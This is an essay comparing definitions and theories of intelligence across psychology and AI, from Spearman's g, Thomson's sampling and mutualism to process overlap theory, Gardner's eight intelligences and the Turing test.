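# Rival definitions of intelligence in humans and machines

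## What a definition of intelligence is for, and how many there are

Intelligence is the usual name for whatever allows a person, an animal or a machine to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have had a workable test for it since 1905, biologists look for it in other species, and computer scientists try to build it, but they have never agreed on what it is. Could one definition help explain why some people score higher on a test, how a crow solves a puzzle, and what a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of it) can do?

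A definition fixes what counts as intelligence. David Wechsler, who wrote a widely used series of IQ tests, defined it as a person's overall capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. A theory is a claim about what produces intelligence, and it can turn out to be false. One theory holds that cleverer people have faster nerves. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) describes work by Vernon and Mori, who found correlations of around 0.4 between IQ and the speed of signals in the arm (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one), and a later attempt by Wickett and Vernon that failed to reproduce them. That failure counts against the nerve theory, but no experiment could count against Wechsler's definition, which people can only find more or less useful. A measure assigns a number. An IQ score, for example, places one person's result relative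 to everybody else's, with the average at about 100.

In computer science, definitions of intelligence are harder to separate from measures of it. Legg and Hutter surveyed proposed definitions and tests of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and gave up trying to sort one from the other, because many proposals fall somewhere in between and some of their inventors say theirs are both.

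Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, recounts an argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that the field doesn't need a definition. The Wright brothers went from gliders to flights of tens of miles without defining flight, and people can see AI models improve without defining intelligence. Vastola finds this reasonable but still wants a working definition, to separate questions that researchers can act on from purely philosophical ones. The analogy is also less useful for comparing unlike things. People could see without a definition that the aeroplane of 1905 was better than the one of 1903, but to decide whether it flew better than a swallow, they would have to choose between range, load and control. Comparing a person with a crow or a language model requires the same kind of choice.

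Researchers are also trying to explain different things. Psychologists who give tests mostly want to explain differences between people. Others want to explain what happens, step by step, in a person's mind when they solve a problem, which would still need explaining if everyone had exactly equal ability. Biologists ask why one species can do what another cannot. The abilities of machines are a separate matter, because a machine can be superb at one task and hopeless at a similar one in ways that would be strange in a person.

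The psychologist Arthur Jensen based his position on one of these distinctions. In *The g Factor*, Jensen (1998) reserved the word "intelligence" for the processes of the nervous system that let an animal perceive, learn, remember and solve problems. In that sense, all biologically normal members of a species have the same intelligence, so an IQ test cannot rank them by it. To describe differences among people, he wanted to replace the word with measurable abilities and g, the general factor that summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. James Flynn thought this went too far. In *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), he replied that psychologists have to define intelligence on two levels, only one of which has to provide numbers for testing predictions about, say, school results.

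### Counting the definitions

In 1921 the editors of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked fourteen leading American psychologists what intelligence was and how to measure it, and received fourteen definitions. Edward Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, proposed "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact", after remarking that all such definitions are pragmatic. Lewis Terman, who had revised the French psychologist Alfred Binet's 1905 test for American use, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly. S. S. Colvin of Brown University defined it as the capacity to learn, and applied this definition to animals as well.

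Thorndike was more cautious about the tests than his definition suggests. He thought a twelve-year-old boy's score would predict fairly well how he would cope with book-learning, less well how he would think about a machine or a crop, and perhaps less well still how he would deal with people. In his view, anyone who assumed that the score measured one general power behind every intellectual task was ignoring what psychologists already knew.

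Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 in their book *What Is Intelligence?* Jensen counts twenty-five contributors, while Urbina and Dillon (2024), in the encyclopedia article *Intelligence*, count twenty-four. Sternberg and Detterman needed fifty-five categories to sort the answers, and concluded that "substantial disagreement on a single definition still abounds".

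Scholars disagree about how much the definitions from the 1921 and 1986 symposia overlapped. Jensen found the 1921 definitions scarcely alike, and could identify only one point of implicit agreement, that intelligence belongs with the "higher mental processes" and not with sensation or perception. He judged the 1986 definitions almost as chaotic. Sternberg and Kaufman concluded nearly the opposite, seeing learning and adaptation to the environment as prominent in both symposia and metacognition (understanding and controlling one's own thinking) as the new theme of 1986. Neither reading is disinterested, since Jensen wanted to retire the word "intelligence" in favour of g, and Sternberg had a theory of his own in which adaptation is central. They also applied different standards of agreement. Two people can both mention learning and still disagree about whether a slow learner with excellent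 judgement is intelligent.

The best evidence of agreement among psychologists is a statement that fifty-two professors signed in the 1990s. It describes intelligence as a very general capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, take it as a sign that experts agree on certain core ideas, but object that it is really a list of examples. The objection is fair, because a list that long is easy to sign when it leaves open which items are essential and how to classify a system that lacks some of them.

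The largest of these collections is *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007). They gathered "70-odd" definitions by their own description, or 71 by their numbering: 18 collective ones, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Sixteen of the collective definitions come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and similar reference works, and the psychologist L. L. Thurstone appears twice. Terman, Colvin and Thurstone also took part in the 1921 symposium, so the three counts can't be added together.

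Legg and Hutter were more hopeful than Jensen. They thought that many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, mean the same thing, and they extracted three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent (a system that acts) interacting with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. Their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, combines these features. The definitions do overlap, but unevenly. Nine of the 18 AI researchers use the word "goal", against two of the 35 psychologists, whereas 12 of the 18 collective definitions contain "learn" or "learning". Some of the psychologists do write of purposes or ends, which supports Legg and Hutter's case, but their combined definition is still closer to how computer scientists talk.

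Claims that there are hundreds of theories of intelligence go beyond any of these counts and confuse theories with definitions. The 71 entries are definitions, and most of them contain no theory. A dictionary that defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge, for example, does not explain what produces that capacity. *Intelligence across humans and machines*, a 2023 scholarly review, also mixes the two, calling its entries "theories" in the text and "definitions" in a table heading. Counting every definition, theory and test as a theory might well give a total in the hundreds, but that total would mean little.

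The 71 entries also don't all answer the same question. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) offers a way to sort them by scope, from acting rationally in the moment, to improving over a lifetime by learning, to the full human range, including language, feelings and social life. A controller like a thermostat could have a little of the narrowest kind of intelligence and none of the others.

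### Letting a test decide

One solution is to define intelligence by its tests. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in the *New Republic* that intelligence is what the tests of intelligence test. The remark is famous mostly because it is criticized. Sternberg and Kaufman call it "empty and circular". Two years before Boring wrote, Terman (1921) had warned in his contribution to *Intelligence and Its Measurement* against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass a given scale. Urbina and Dillon think that many psychologists have used Boring's definition as a working one anyway, partly because they had nothing better.

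Boring's claim was more modest than his critics suggest. Chen (2026) reports in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that Boring admitted the definition was narrow and offered it as a starting point, to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He trusted the tests because, although every item calls on some special ability, he expected these abilities to cancel out over many items and leave the common factor. The definition is still circular, because somebody has to decide which tests are intelligence tests, and that decision needs an idea of intelligence that did not come from the tests. For schoolchildren, a century of evidence about what the scores predict can guide the decision, but there is much less evidence to guide it for a crow or a computer program.

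Alan Turing, the British mathematician, did something similar for machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to discuss and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling them from people correctly after five minutes.

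Machines have now done much better than that. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the three-way version in 2025 with five-minute conversations. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it, rather than the real person, to be the human 73 per cent of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent. AI models have improved a great deal since, so a short conversation with an ordinary judge is no longer a hard test for them.

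Few people thought this settled the argument. The game rewards passing for a person, so a machine that can do a hard sum instantly has to hide it, and a crow cannot play at all. Critics have also long objected that a machine could in principle pass by looking up stored replies. Vastola objects more generally that a pass mark divides the world into intelligent and unintelligent things, when nearly every ability comes in degrees and nobody knows where the line should go. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed other proposed tests, based on compressing data, playing competitive games and taking batteries of psychological tests, and remarked that few researchers had heard of any alternative to Turing's.

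### Carnap's four criteria

If definitions cannot be true or false, we need another way to choose between them. Chen, following the AI researcher Pei Wang, borrows one from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had a similar problem with the word "probability". Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that scientists can use. He proposed four criteria for judging how satisfactory the replacement is.

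The first criterion is similarity to ordinary use. The new concept should fit most cases in which people already use the word, though it may depart from some. Zoologists made a useful departure when they stopped counting whales as fish. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact but would fail this criterion. Similarity is harder to judge than it looks because ordinary use varies. Sternberg and Kaufman report that Chewa adults in Zambia count cooperativeness and obedience as important to intelligence, and that a word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious.

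An exact definition needs words that keep the same meaning from case to case. Chen objects to a dictionary definition that relies on "understand" and "learn well" because scientists have not precisely defined either term. Chen also gives "memory" as an example of a word that means different things for people and computers.

A fruitful concept helps scientists state general laws, and temperature is the model example. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity exactly by describing a test, then dropped it after finding that it had no connection to anything else. Chen turns fruitfulness into two practical checks: whether researchers can test for the property at reasonable cost, and whether higher test scores go with better performance outside the test. Simplicity matters least, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that meet the other criteria equally well.

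Boring's definition shows how the criteria can conflict. Chen rates it well on exactness and, for people, on fruitfulness, since IQ scores correlate with school achievement and much else. It does badly on similarity because it excludes infants, dogs and anyone else who cannot sit the test. Average scores have also risen by 5 to 25 points a generation, which on Boring's definition means that people became that much more intelligent, and many scholars do not believe this. For machines, the definition's fruitfulness is also in doubt, because developers can build a program specifically for IQ puzzles or train one on text that happens to contain them. Chen also marks the definition down on simplicity because IQ tests are complicated to build and score, but this objection is weaker, since a short definition can refer to a complicated instrument.

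Chen wants a single definition so that "intelligent" means the same thing in "this program is more intelligent than that one" and "she is more intelligent than he." Carnap's work on probability is a precedent against this. He concluded that people had been using "probability" for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. Jensen proposes a similar split for "intelligence," keeping the word for comparisons between species and finding other terms for differences between people.

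## The general factor in human test scores

Jensen preferred g to the word "intelligence" partly because psychologists can calculate g from test scores. The calculation goes back to Charles Spearman, an English psychologist who reported in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in other, seemingly unrelated subjects. For 24 children at a village school, he compared rankings of their cleverness and common sense with their results on sensory tests, such as telling one musical pitch from another. Cleverness at school correlated with common sense at 0.55, and these rankings correlated with the sensory tests at 0.38 on average.

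Later researchers found the same pattern of positive correlations in almost every set of mental tests, and named it the positive manifold. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) gives an average correlation of about 0.30, which is low enough that many people have a good vocabulary but a poor sense of direction.

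Spearman invented factor analysis to summarise such correlations by a few underlying variables, and he thought one general variable was enough. In his model, each score combines a general factor, g, which all the tests share, with a part specific to that test. A test's "loading" is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing two tests have in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

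Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on g, a puzzle test 0.7 and a memory test 0.6. Vocabulary then correlates with puzzles at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and with memory at 0.48, while puzzles correlate with memory at 0.42. In practice, a psychologist starts with the correlations and calculates the loadings from them. Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of vocabulary's loading. A squared loading is also the share of a test's variance that g accounts for, which is 64 per cent for vocabulary, 49 per cent for puzzles and 36 per cent for memory.

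A model with a single factor, g, can nearly always fit the correlations among three tests, because it has three loadings to match three correlations. With four tests it can fail, because four loadings have to reproduce six correlations. It does fail on large batteries, where two tests about words, for example, usually correlate more strongly than their loadings on g can explain.

### The CHC model

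The usual remedy is to add factors between g and the individual tests. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, which test publishers now widely use to design IQ tests, has three levels. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities, close to what single tests measure. The middle level consists of about ten broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. The top level is g, which summarises the correlations among the broad abilities instead of among the tests directly.

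The broad abilities behave differently enough to be worth separating. Fluid reasoning peaks around age 20 and then declines, while knowledge keeps growing for much of life. Raymond Cattell distinguished the two, and his student John Horn extended the distinction to nine or ten abilities. John Carroll then re-analysed 461 sets of test data and published a three-level model in 1993.

The three men disagreed about the top level. Carroll thought the evidence for g was overwhelming, whereas Horn never accepted a general ability. Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg went further and proposed several separate intelligences. The model is compatible with some of this disagreement because it describes how scores correlate without explaining why. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, call it an excellent model of the correlations but object when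 psychologists call it a theory.

### What g predicts

According to Conway and colleagues, g typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence test scores. That is hard to reconcile with an average correlation of 0.30 between tests, which would mean that g explained 30 per cent if every test had the same loading. The share depends on which tests are in the battery and who takes them, so it is not a fixed property of the human mind.

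Scores on g also correlate with school achievement, income, health and lifespan. The link with school achievement is well established, but its direction is less clear. Psychologists traditionally assumed that ability drives learning, not the reverse. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* (2025) contrasts this with newer accounts in which doing mathematics also builds ability. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* (2023) explains that, on such accounts, the link between particular abilities and achievement should grow stronger as children get older. If these accounts are right, the correlation between ten-year-olds' IQs and their marks partly reflects the effect schooling has already had on their IQs.

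The argument over job performance is about how strongly it correlates with test scores. For years the standard estimate was 0.51, from a 1998 meta-analysis by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They had corrected the raw correlation for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings and for range restriction, which arises because an employer can usually observe only the people it hired. If it hired high scorers, the low scorers who might have done badly are missing from the data, and the correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants.

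In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that meta-analysts had corrected far too much for range restriction by applying the same adjustment to every study, including those with little or no restriction. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, from SIOP, the American society for work psychologists, covers the dispute and reports Sackett's finding that structured interviews may predict performance better than ability tests do.

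The older estimate also relied heavily on data from more than fifty years ago. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pooled only studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. The raw correlation with job performance was 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. At 0.22, ability accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance in performance, compared with 26 per cent at 0.51.

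Defenders of the tests reply that the ratings are the weak point. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023) cites the US Army's Project A, in which general ability correlated at only 0.15 with what supervisors' and colleagues' ratings had in common. It correlated at 0.65 (0.47 before correction for range restriction) with general soldiering proficiency, a measure that combined ratings with tests of job knowledge and hands-on tests of the work. Other critics object that the lower estimates don't account for job complexity.

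The objection to ratings is reasonable, since a supervisor may be rewarding punctuality or charm. But tests of job knowledge resemble ability tests, so some of the 0.65 may only reflect that people who do well on one test do well on another. 0.22 looks like the better estimate of how well ability tests predict a present-day supervisor's ratings. The tests probably predict how well people can do the work more accurately than they predict ratings, though 0.65 may be too high.

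### The same correlations without g

These figures do not establish whether g causes test scores or only summarises them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, use thermometers to explain the difference. If the readings of several thermometers rise and fall together, factor analysis will produce one factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many figures that move together, but it does not cause any of them. Psychologists call a factor "reflective" if it causes the measurements, as temperature does, and "formative" if it only summarises them, as the index does.

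Most psychologists have treated g as reflective, meaning that it causes the test scores. They have suggested that it is mental energy, speed of processing, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) or the functioning of the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that after a century no candidate has won general acceptance. However g is interpreted, it comes from differences between people, so there would be no g if everyone had identical scores. This makes it awkward to apply g to a single machine.

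In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's correlations could arise without a general factor. In Thomson's model the mind contains many small, independent processes, and each test draws on a random share of them. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same processes.

In a model with 1,000 equally important processes, a person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in the processes it uses. The vocabulary test uses 640 processes drawn at random, the puzzle test 490 and the memory test 360. About 64 per cent of the puzzle test's processes, or 314, are therefore also used by the vocabulary test. The correlation between these two tests is the number of processes they share divided by the square root of 640 × 490, or 314 / 560 = 0.56. A simpler way to calculate it is to take the square root of the product of the two tests' shares of all the processes, √(0.64 × 0.49).

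| Pair of tests | Spearman's model: product of loadings | Thomson's model: processes in common | Thomson's model: square root of product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 314 | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and memory | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 230 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 |
| Puzzles and memory | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 176 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 |

Adding more tests does not distinguish the models. In Thomson's model, a test's loading is the square root of the share of processes it uses, so any set of correlations that fits a single general factor also fits random sampling. The roughly 113 processes common to all three tests in the example have no special role that would justify calling them g, and such shared processes soon disappear as more tests are added. With ten tests that each use half of the thousand processes, every correlation is 0.5, yet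 on average only one process is used by all ten.

Thomson's model implies that tests with high loadings use many processes, but Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings too. They added that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, though the two tasks are obviously related. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. A more basic problem is that Thomson never said what his processes were. Random sampling also does not explain why tests cluster into broad abilities.

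### Mutualism

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different way that a positive manifold could arise without a general cause. In their theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child who knows more words can reason about more things, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. The theory's mathematics comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence.

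For two abilities the growth equation is:

dx₁/dt = a·x₁·(1 − x₁/K₁) + a·m·x₁·x₂/K₁

Here x₁ is the child's present vocabulary, x₂ is her present reasoning, and a sets how fast vocabulary grows. K₁, which depends on both genes and environment, is the ceiling vocabulary would reach without help from reasoning. The first term gives ordinary S-shaped growth that levels off at this ceiling. The second term adds the help from reasoning, with strength m. Reasoning has a matching equation. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂, so vocabulary ends up at its own ceiling plus a fraction of the child's final reasoning ability.

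Suppose the ceilings for vocabulary and reasoning are equally variable and completely uncorrelated, so that no child starts with a general advantage. If m is 0.15 in both directions, the adult abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), or about 0.29. Quite weak help between abilities is therefore enough to produce correlations of the size psychologists usually find. Van der Maas and colleagues report that when many abilities all help one another equally, the model implies exactly the same pattern of scores as a single factor with equal loadings.

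Testing people once therefore can't distinguish mutualism from g, but testing them repeatedly might. If g causes both vocabulary and reasoning, and neither affects the other, a child's vocabulary should have no influence of its own on how fast her reasoning improves. Mutualism predicts that each ability speeds up growth in the other.

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested whether vocabulary and reasoning help each other develop. They tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted the scores far better than a g model or a model in which only reasoning helps vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling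 Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019) found the same pattern at a younger age, over three rounds of testing.

Support for mutualism has looked weaker since 2023, when Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, re-analysed the data from the 14-to-25-year-olds and argued that the effect could be regression to the mean. If two teenagers have the same reasoning score on the first test but one has a much larger vocabulary, she is more likely to have scored below her usual level in reasoning, because the two abilities tend to go together. Her reasoning score will probably be higher next time even if neither teenager has learned anything. An analysis that compares people with equal starting scores, as the original one did, can make this look like growth.

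When Sorjonen and colleagues dropped the adjustment for starting scores, the standardised effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning fell from 0.20 to −0.02. They also ran the analysis backwards in time, which should have reversed the sign of a real effect. The effect stayed positive, although it was small and not statistically significant.

This removes much of the support that the 2017 study gave to mutualism, but it does not refute the theory. In the growth equation, an ability's growth rate depends on its current level, so a test of the theory should adjust for starting scores. But the same adjustment produced spurious effects in simulations where nobody's ability had changed, even when the tests were highly reliable.

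Researchers have since had the same argument over new data. Ren and colleagues reported in 2026 that fluid reasoning and associative learning (forming connections between pieces of information) reinforced each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested three times. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026), Sorjonen, Melin and Melin fitted five models to simulated data with the same correlations, because they did not have the original scores. Only the type of model that Ren's team had used suggested that the two abilities reinforced each other, and even in that model only the effect of learning on reasoning was statistically significant. A model in which neither ability directly influenced the other fitted very well.

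Long-term studies of children also cause difficulties for a simple causal g. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four such studies. In the one that tested children three times, a year apart, the pattern of correlations between children hardly changed, but the children who improved across the board in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. Across the project, g was stable over time but only very weakly related to the processes the researchers believe drive development. This last result needs some caution, because two of the studies used model-generated scores to extend two real rounds of testing to ten, and the researchers have their own theory of development to support.

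A defender of g can fairly answer that Spearman set out to explain differences between children, not changes within one child. But this answer gives up the natural idea that a child's scores rise together because her general ability is rising. The results do not clearly favour mutualism either. In a training study of children aged five to seven, processes were much less correlated within each child over time than between children.

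### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway returned to Thomson's idea in 2016 and specified which processes the tests share. In their process overlap theory, a test item requires two kinds of processes. Some, such as mentally rotating a shape, belong to one domain. Others are executive processes, which direct attention in any domain, for instance by keeping the goal in mind or ignoring distractions. Many different tests draw on executive processes, so scores correlate across domains, but no single process contributes to every item.

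The theory also changes how the processes combine. A person who is weak in one spatial process can make up for it with another spatial process, but not with a good vocabulary or good attention. To solve a spatial puzzle, she must meet both its spatial and its executive demands. If she has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the spatial demands and a 50 per cent chance of meeting the executive ones, she solves the puzzle 45 per cent of the time. Improving her spatial skills alone can't raise that above 50 per cent.

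Unlike Thomson's model, this one produces broad abilities, because tests in the same domain share domain-specific processes as well as executive ones. It also explains why fluid reasoning tests have especially high loadings on g, if they rely on executive processes more than other tests do.

Conway and colleagues checked this by simulating 1,000 people, each with 200 uncorrelated processes. On average, items on the fluid reasoning tests used 14 executive processes and six specific ones, while items on the verbal and spatial tests used six executive processes and 14 specific ones. A standard model with g at the top fitted the simulated scores almost perfectly, although the simulation included no general ability.

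Unlike a single causal g, the theory predicts that several independent executive processes each explain a part of g that the others don't. In the simulation, three executive measures explained about 16 per cent each. Studies of real people have not shown this pattern. Conway and colleagues re-analysed three earlier studies, with samples of 243, 234 and 945, and found that only one of the three executive functions (inhibition, updating and shifting) made a contribution of its own. They attributed this largely to problems with how the earlier studies had measured attention.

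Two other 2021 papers reanalysed existing data. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues, 2021) used data from 228 adults and found that selective attention, sustained attention and speed of simple decisions all explained the same portion of g. Controlling for them hardly weakened the correlations between reasoning, memory and speed tests. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) used data from 237 young adults, with several tasks for each executive process. Each process had only a small and inconsistent relationship with fluid reasoning. General speed was somewhat more strongly related to fluid reasoning, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.36 in absolute value.

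Troche and colleagues think it is too early to reject the theory, because other executive processes might behave as it predicts. Standard attention tasks are also poor at measuring differences between people, because experimenters designed them to produce the same effect in nearly everybody. But supporters can't defend the theory this way indefinitely. They need to say which processes matter and measure them well enough that a failure would count against the theory.

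### How defenders of g reply

Critics of g have shown that a general cause is unnecessary, but they haven't shown that there isn't one. Defenders of g can point out that very different test batteries produce almost the same factor. Procopio and colleagues cite a study in which the g factors from different batteries correlated at 0.99. Sampling theories can also explain this result, because two large and varied batteries drawn from the same pool of processes should rank people in nearly the same way.

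Genetic studies also support a general factor. Genetic influences on different tests usually overlap more than the scores do, with correlations typically above 0.60. In a study of 12 tests, Procopio and colleagues extracted a single factor from this overlap that accounted for 46.8 per cent of the genetic variance. When they removed it, the average genetic correlation between tests fell from 0.45 to −0.07.

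That fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose their factor to capture as much of the overlap as possible and did not claim that one factor described the data best. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (2024) reports that, for a somewhat different set of 12 tests, a single genetic factor fitted poorly and three correlated factors fitted much better. The rival theories also predict genetic overlap. If a gene affects one of Thomson's processes, it affects every test that uses the process. Under mutualism, a gene that raises the ceiling for vocabulary will eventually raise reasoning too.

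The defenders' best evidence may come from training studies. If executive processes limit performance on all tasks, or if abilities strongly help one another, then practising one ability should improve others. Early reports that training working memory raised fluid reasoning did not hold up later. This failure is compatible with mutualism, because the help that theory requires is weak and may take years to add up, but it does not support process overlap theory.

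*Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a 2016 reply to Kovacs and Conway, suggests a possible compromise in which g might be formative in biology but is probably reflective in psychology. Many unrelated features of the brain could add up to a general level of functioning, which would then affect performance on every test. Troche and colleagues consider a similar idea, with the condition of the brain's white matter as one candidate. On this view, there may be no single thing in the brain that is g, but an IQ score would still measure something that causes a person to do well or badly. Kovacs and Conway reject the claim that an IQ score measures such a cause. In *What Is IQ?*, they treat the score as an index of several abilities, in the way that a price index summarises the prices of many goods.

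## Theories of several separate intelligences

Kovacs and Conway doubt that an IQ score measures one thing, but they use the same kinds of tests as the defenders of g. The psychologists Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg object that the tests leave out too much of what people do well. Gardner wanted skill in music, movement and understanding people to count as intelligence, while Sternberg wanted to include creativity and practical sense.

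### Gardner's eight intelligences

In 1979 a Dutch foundation gave researchers at Harvard a large grant to study human potential. Gardner's part was to write a book on what the biological and behavioural sciences had learned about human thinking. At the time, he spent his mornings studying brain damage and his afternoons studying how children learn to sing, draw and tell stories. He combined both lines of research in *Frames of Mind* (1983, reissued in 2011).

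Gardner defines an intelligence as a biologically based potential to process a certain kind of information, which people can use to solve problems or make things that their culture values. He began with seven:

- linguistic
- logical-mathematical
- spatial
- musical
- bodily-kinesthetic (skilled control of one's own body)
- interpersonal (understanding other people)
- intrapersonal (understanding oneself)

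In the 1990s Howard Gardner added an eighth, naturalist intelligence, the ability to tell apart plants, animals and other things in nature. He also considered an "existential" intelligence for thinking about life's big questions, but was not convinced it qualified. In his theory everyone has all eight, in different proportions.

A candidate intelligence must first be useful and important in at least some cultures. Gardner rejected face recognition because he thought that cultures did not value it highly, although it seems to have its own brain area and course of development. The list therefore depends partly on what people value. Gardner then judges the remaining candidates against eight criteria, and the table shows the evidence he gives for musical intelligence in *In a Nutshell*, his summary of the theory.

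| Criterion | Gardner's evidence for music |
|---|---|
| Brain damage can destroy it or spare it separately | Amusia, the loss of musical ability |
| Prodigies and other exceptional people have it to an unusual degree | Yehudi Menuhin, who was performing internationally by the age of ten; autistic children who play beautifully but cannot otherwise communicate |
| It has a core mental operation | Sensitivity to the relations between pitches |
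| It develops along its own path, from novice to expert | Signs of a "raw" ability in infants |
| It has an evolutionary history | Birdsong; the role of music in Stone Age societies |
| People can express it in symbols | Musical notation |
| Experiments can separate it from other abilities | None given |
| Tests of it correlate more with one another than with tests of other abilities | None given |

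An ability does not have to meet every criterion to count as an intelligence, and Gardner admits that the choice is "reminiscent more of an artistic judgment than of a scientific assessment". John White, a philosopher of education, objected that a psychologist with a different background would have chosen different criteria and ended up with a different list. *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences* (2011), a chapter by Davis, Christodoulou, Seider and Gardner, concedes that Gardner's training influenced the theory but denies that this is a flaw, noting that he drew on several disciplines. That makes the list better informed, but it doesn't give researchers a way to settle whether, say, humour belongs on it.

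Gardner thought brain damage might be the most instructive evidence. If a stroke destroys a woman's speech and leaves her musical ability intact, the two probably depend on partly separate systems in the brain. But g describes how abilities vary from person to person, and separate systems can vary together. The heart and kidneys are separate organs, for example, yet people with healthy hearts also tend to have healthy kidneys.

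### Testing the eight

Only the last criterion in the table directly concerns how abilities vary together across people. Gardner accepted in 1983 that there would be "cause for concern" if test results went against his list.

Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon looked for such results in *Beyond g* (2006). They gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability. For most of the intelligences, they included measures that did not depend on words.

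The tests of purely cognitive abilities, including language, mathematics, spatial thinking, nature and understanding other people, all correlated with general ability. The tests of music and bodily skill did not correlate significantly with it, and neither did one of the two tests of self-understanding. Factor analysis of the whole set produced a large general factor. The two tests with the highest loadings were a mathematical reasoning test and a classification task for naturalist intelligence, which Gardner had added because he thought it met his criteria for a separate intelligence.

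This is evidence against Gardner's theory for most of the intelligences on his list. The theory fits the results for music and movement better, although Visser could have missed a weak correlation, since in a sample of 200 a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. A defender of g could also concede that these two are separate without giving up much of the theory, because many psychologists would call them talents rather than intelligences.

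Gardner usually responds to evidence from tests by arguing that the tests measure the wrong thing. Many test items can be solved in more than one way, so a person might solve a puzzle about shapes by reasoning in words. Pencil-and-paper tests also leave out abilities that involve handling objects or dealing with people. In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, a reply to another critic, Lynn Waterhouse, Gardner and Moran (2006) call for "intelligence-fair" tests, which would assess bodily skill through movement and social skill through social interaction. In the 1980s Gardner and his colleagues designed fifteen tasks of this kind for young children and found distinctive profiles in some as young as three.

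The objection to pencil-and-paper tests is reasonable, and could explain why tests that all require reading correlate with one another. It is less convincing against Visser, who also used nonverbal measures. Distinctive profiles of ability do not count against g, because the usual correlations between tests are weak enough to allow for them.

Gardner and Moran also suggest that the correlations arise because some people, especially politicians and businesspeople, have "searchlight" profiles, in which all the intelligences are about equally strong. But if many people are about equally good at everything, some at a high level and others at a low one, then their scores on different tests will correlate, which is the same positive manifold that the profiles were meant to explain.

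### What would count against the theory?

If low correlations support the theory and high ones only reveal searchlight profiles, no set of scores could count against it. Davis and colleagues say that no single test can prove or disprove a theory this broad, and compare it to evolution and plate tectonics. Those theories are broad too, but they make predictions that could have failed. For example, plate tectonics predicts that the continents are moving, and geologists can measure whether they are.

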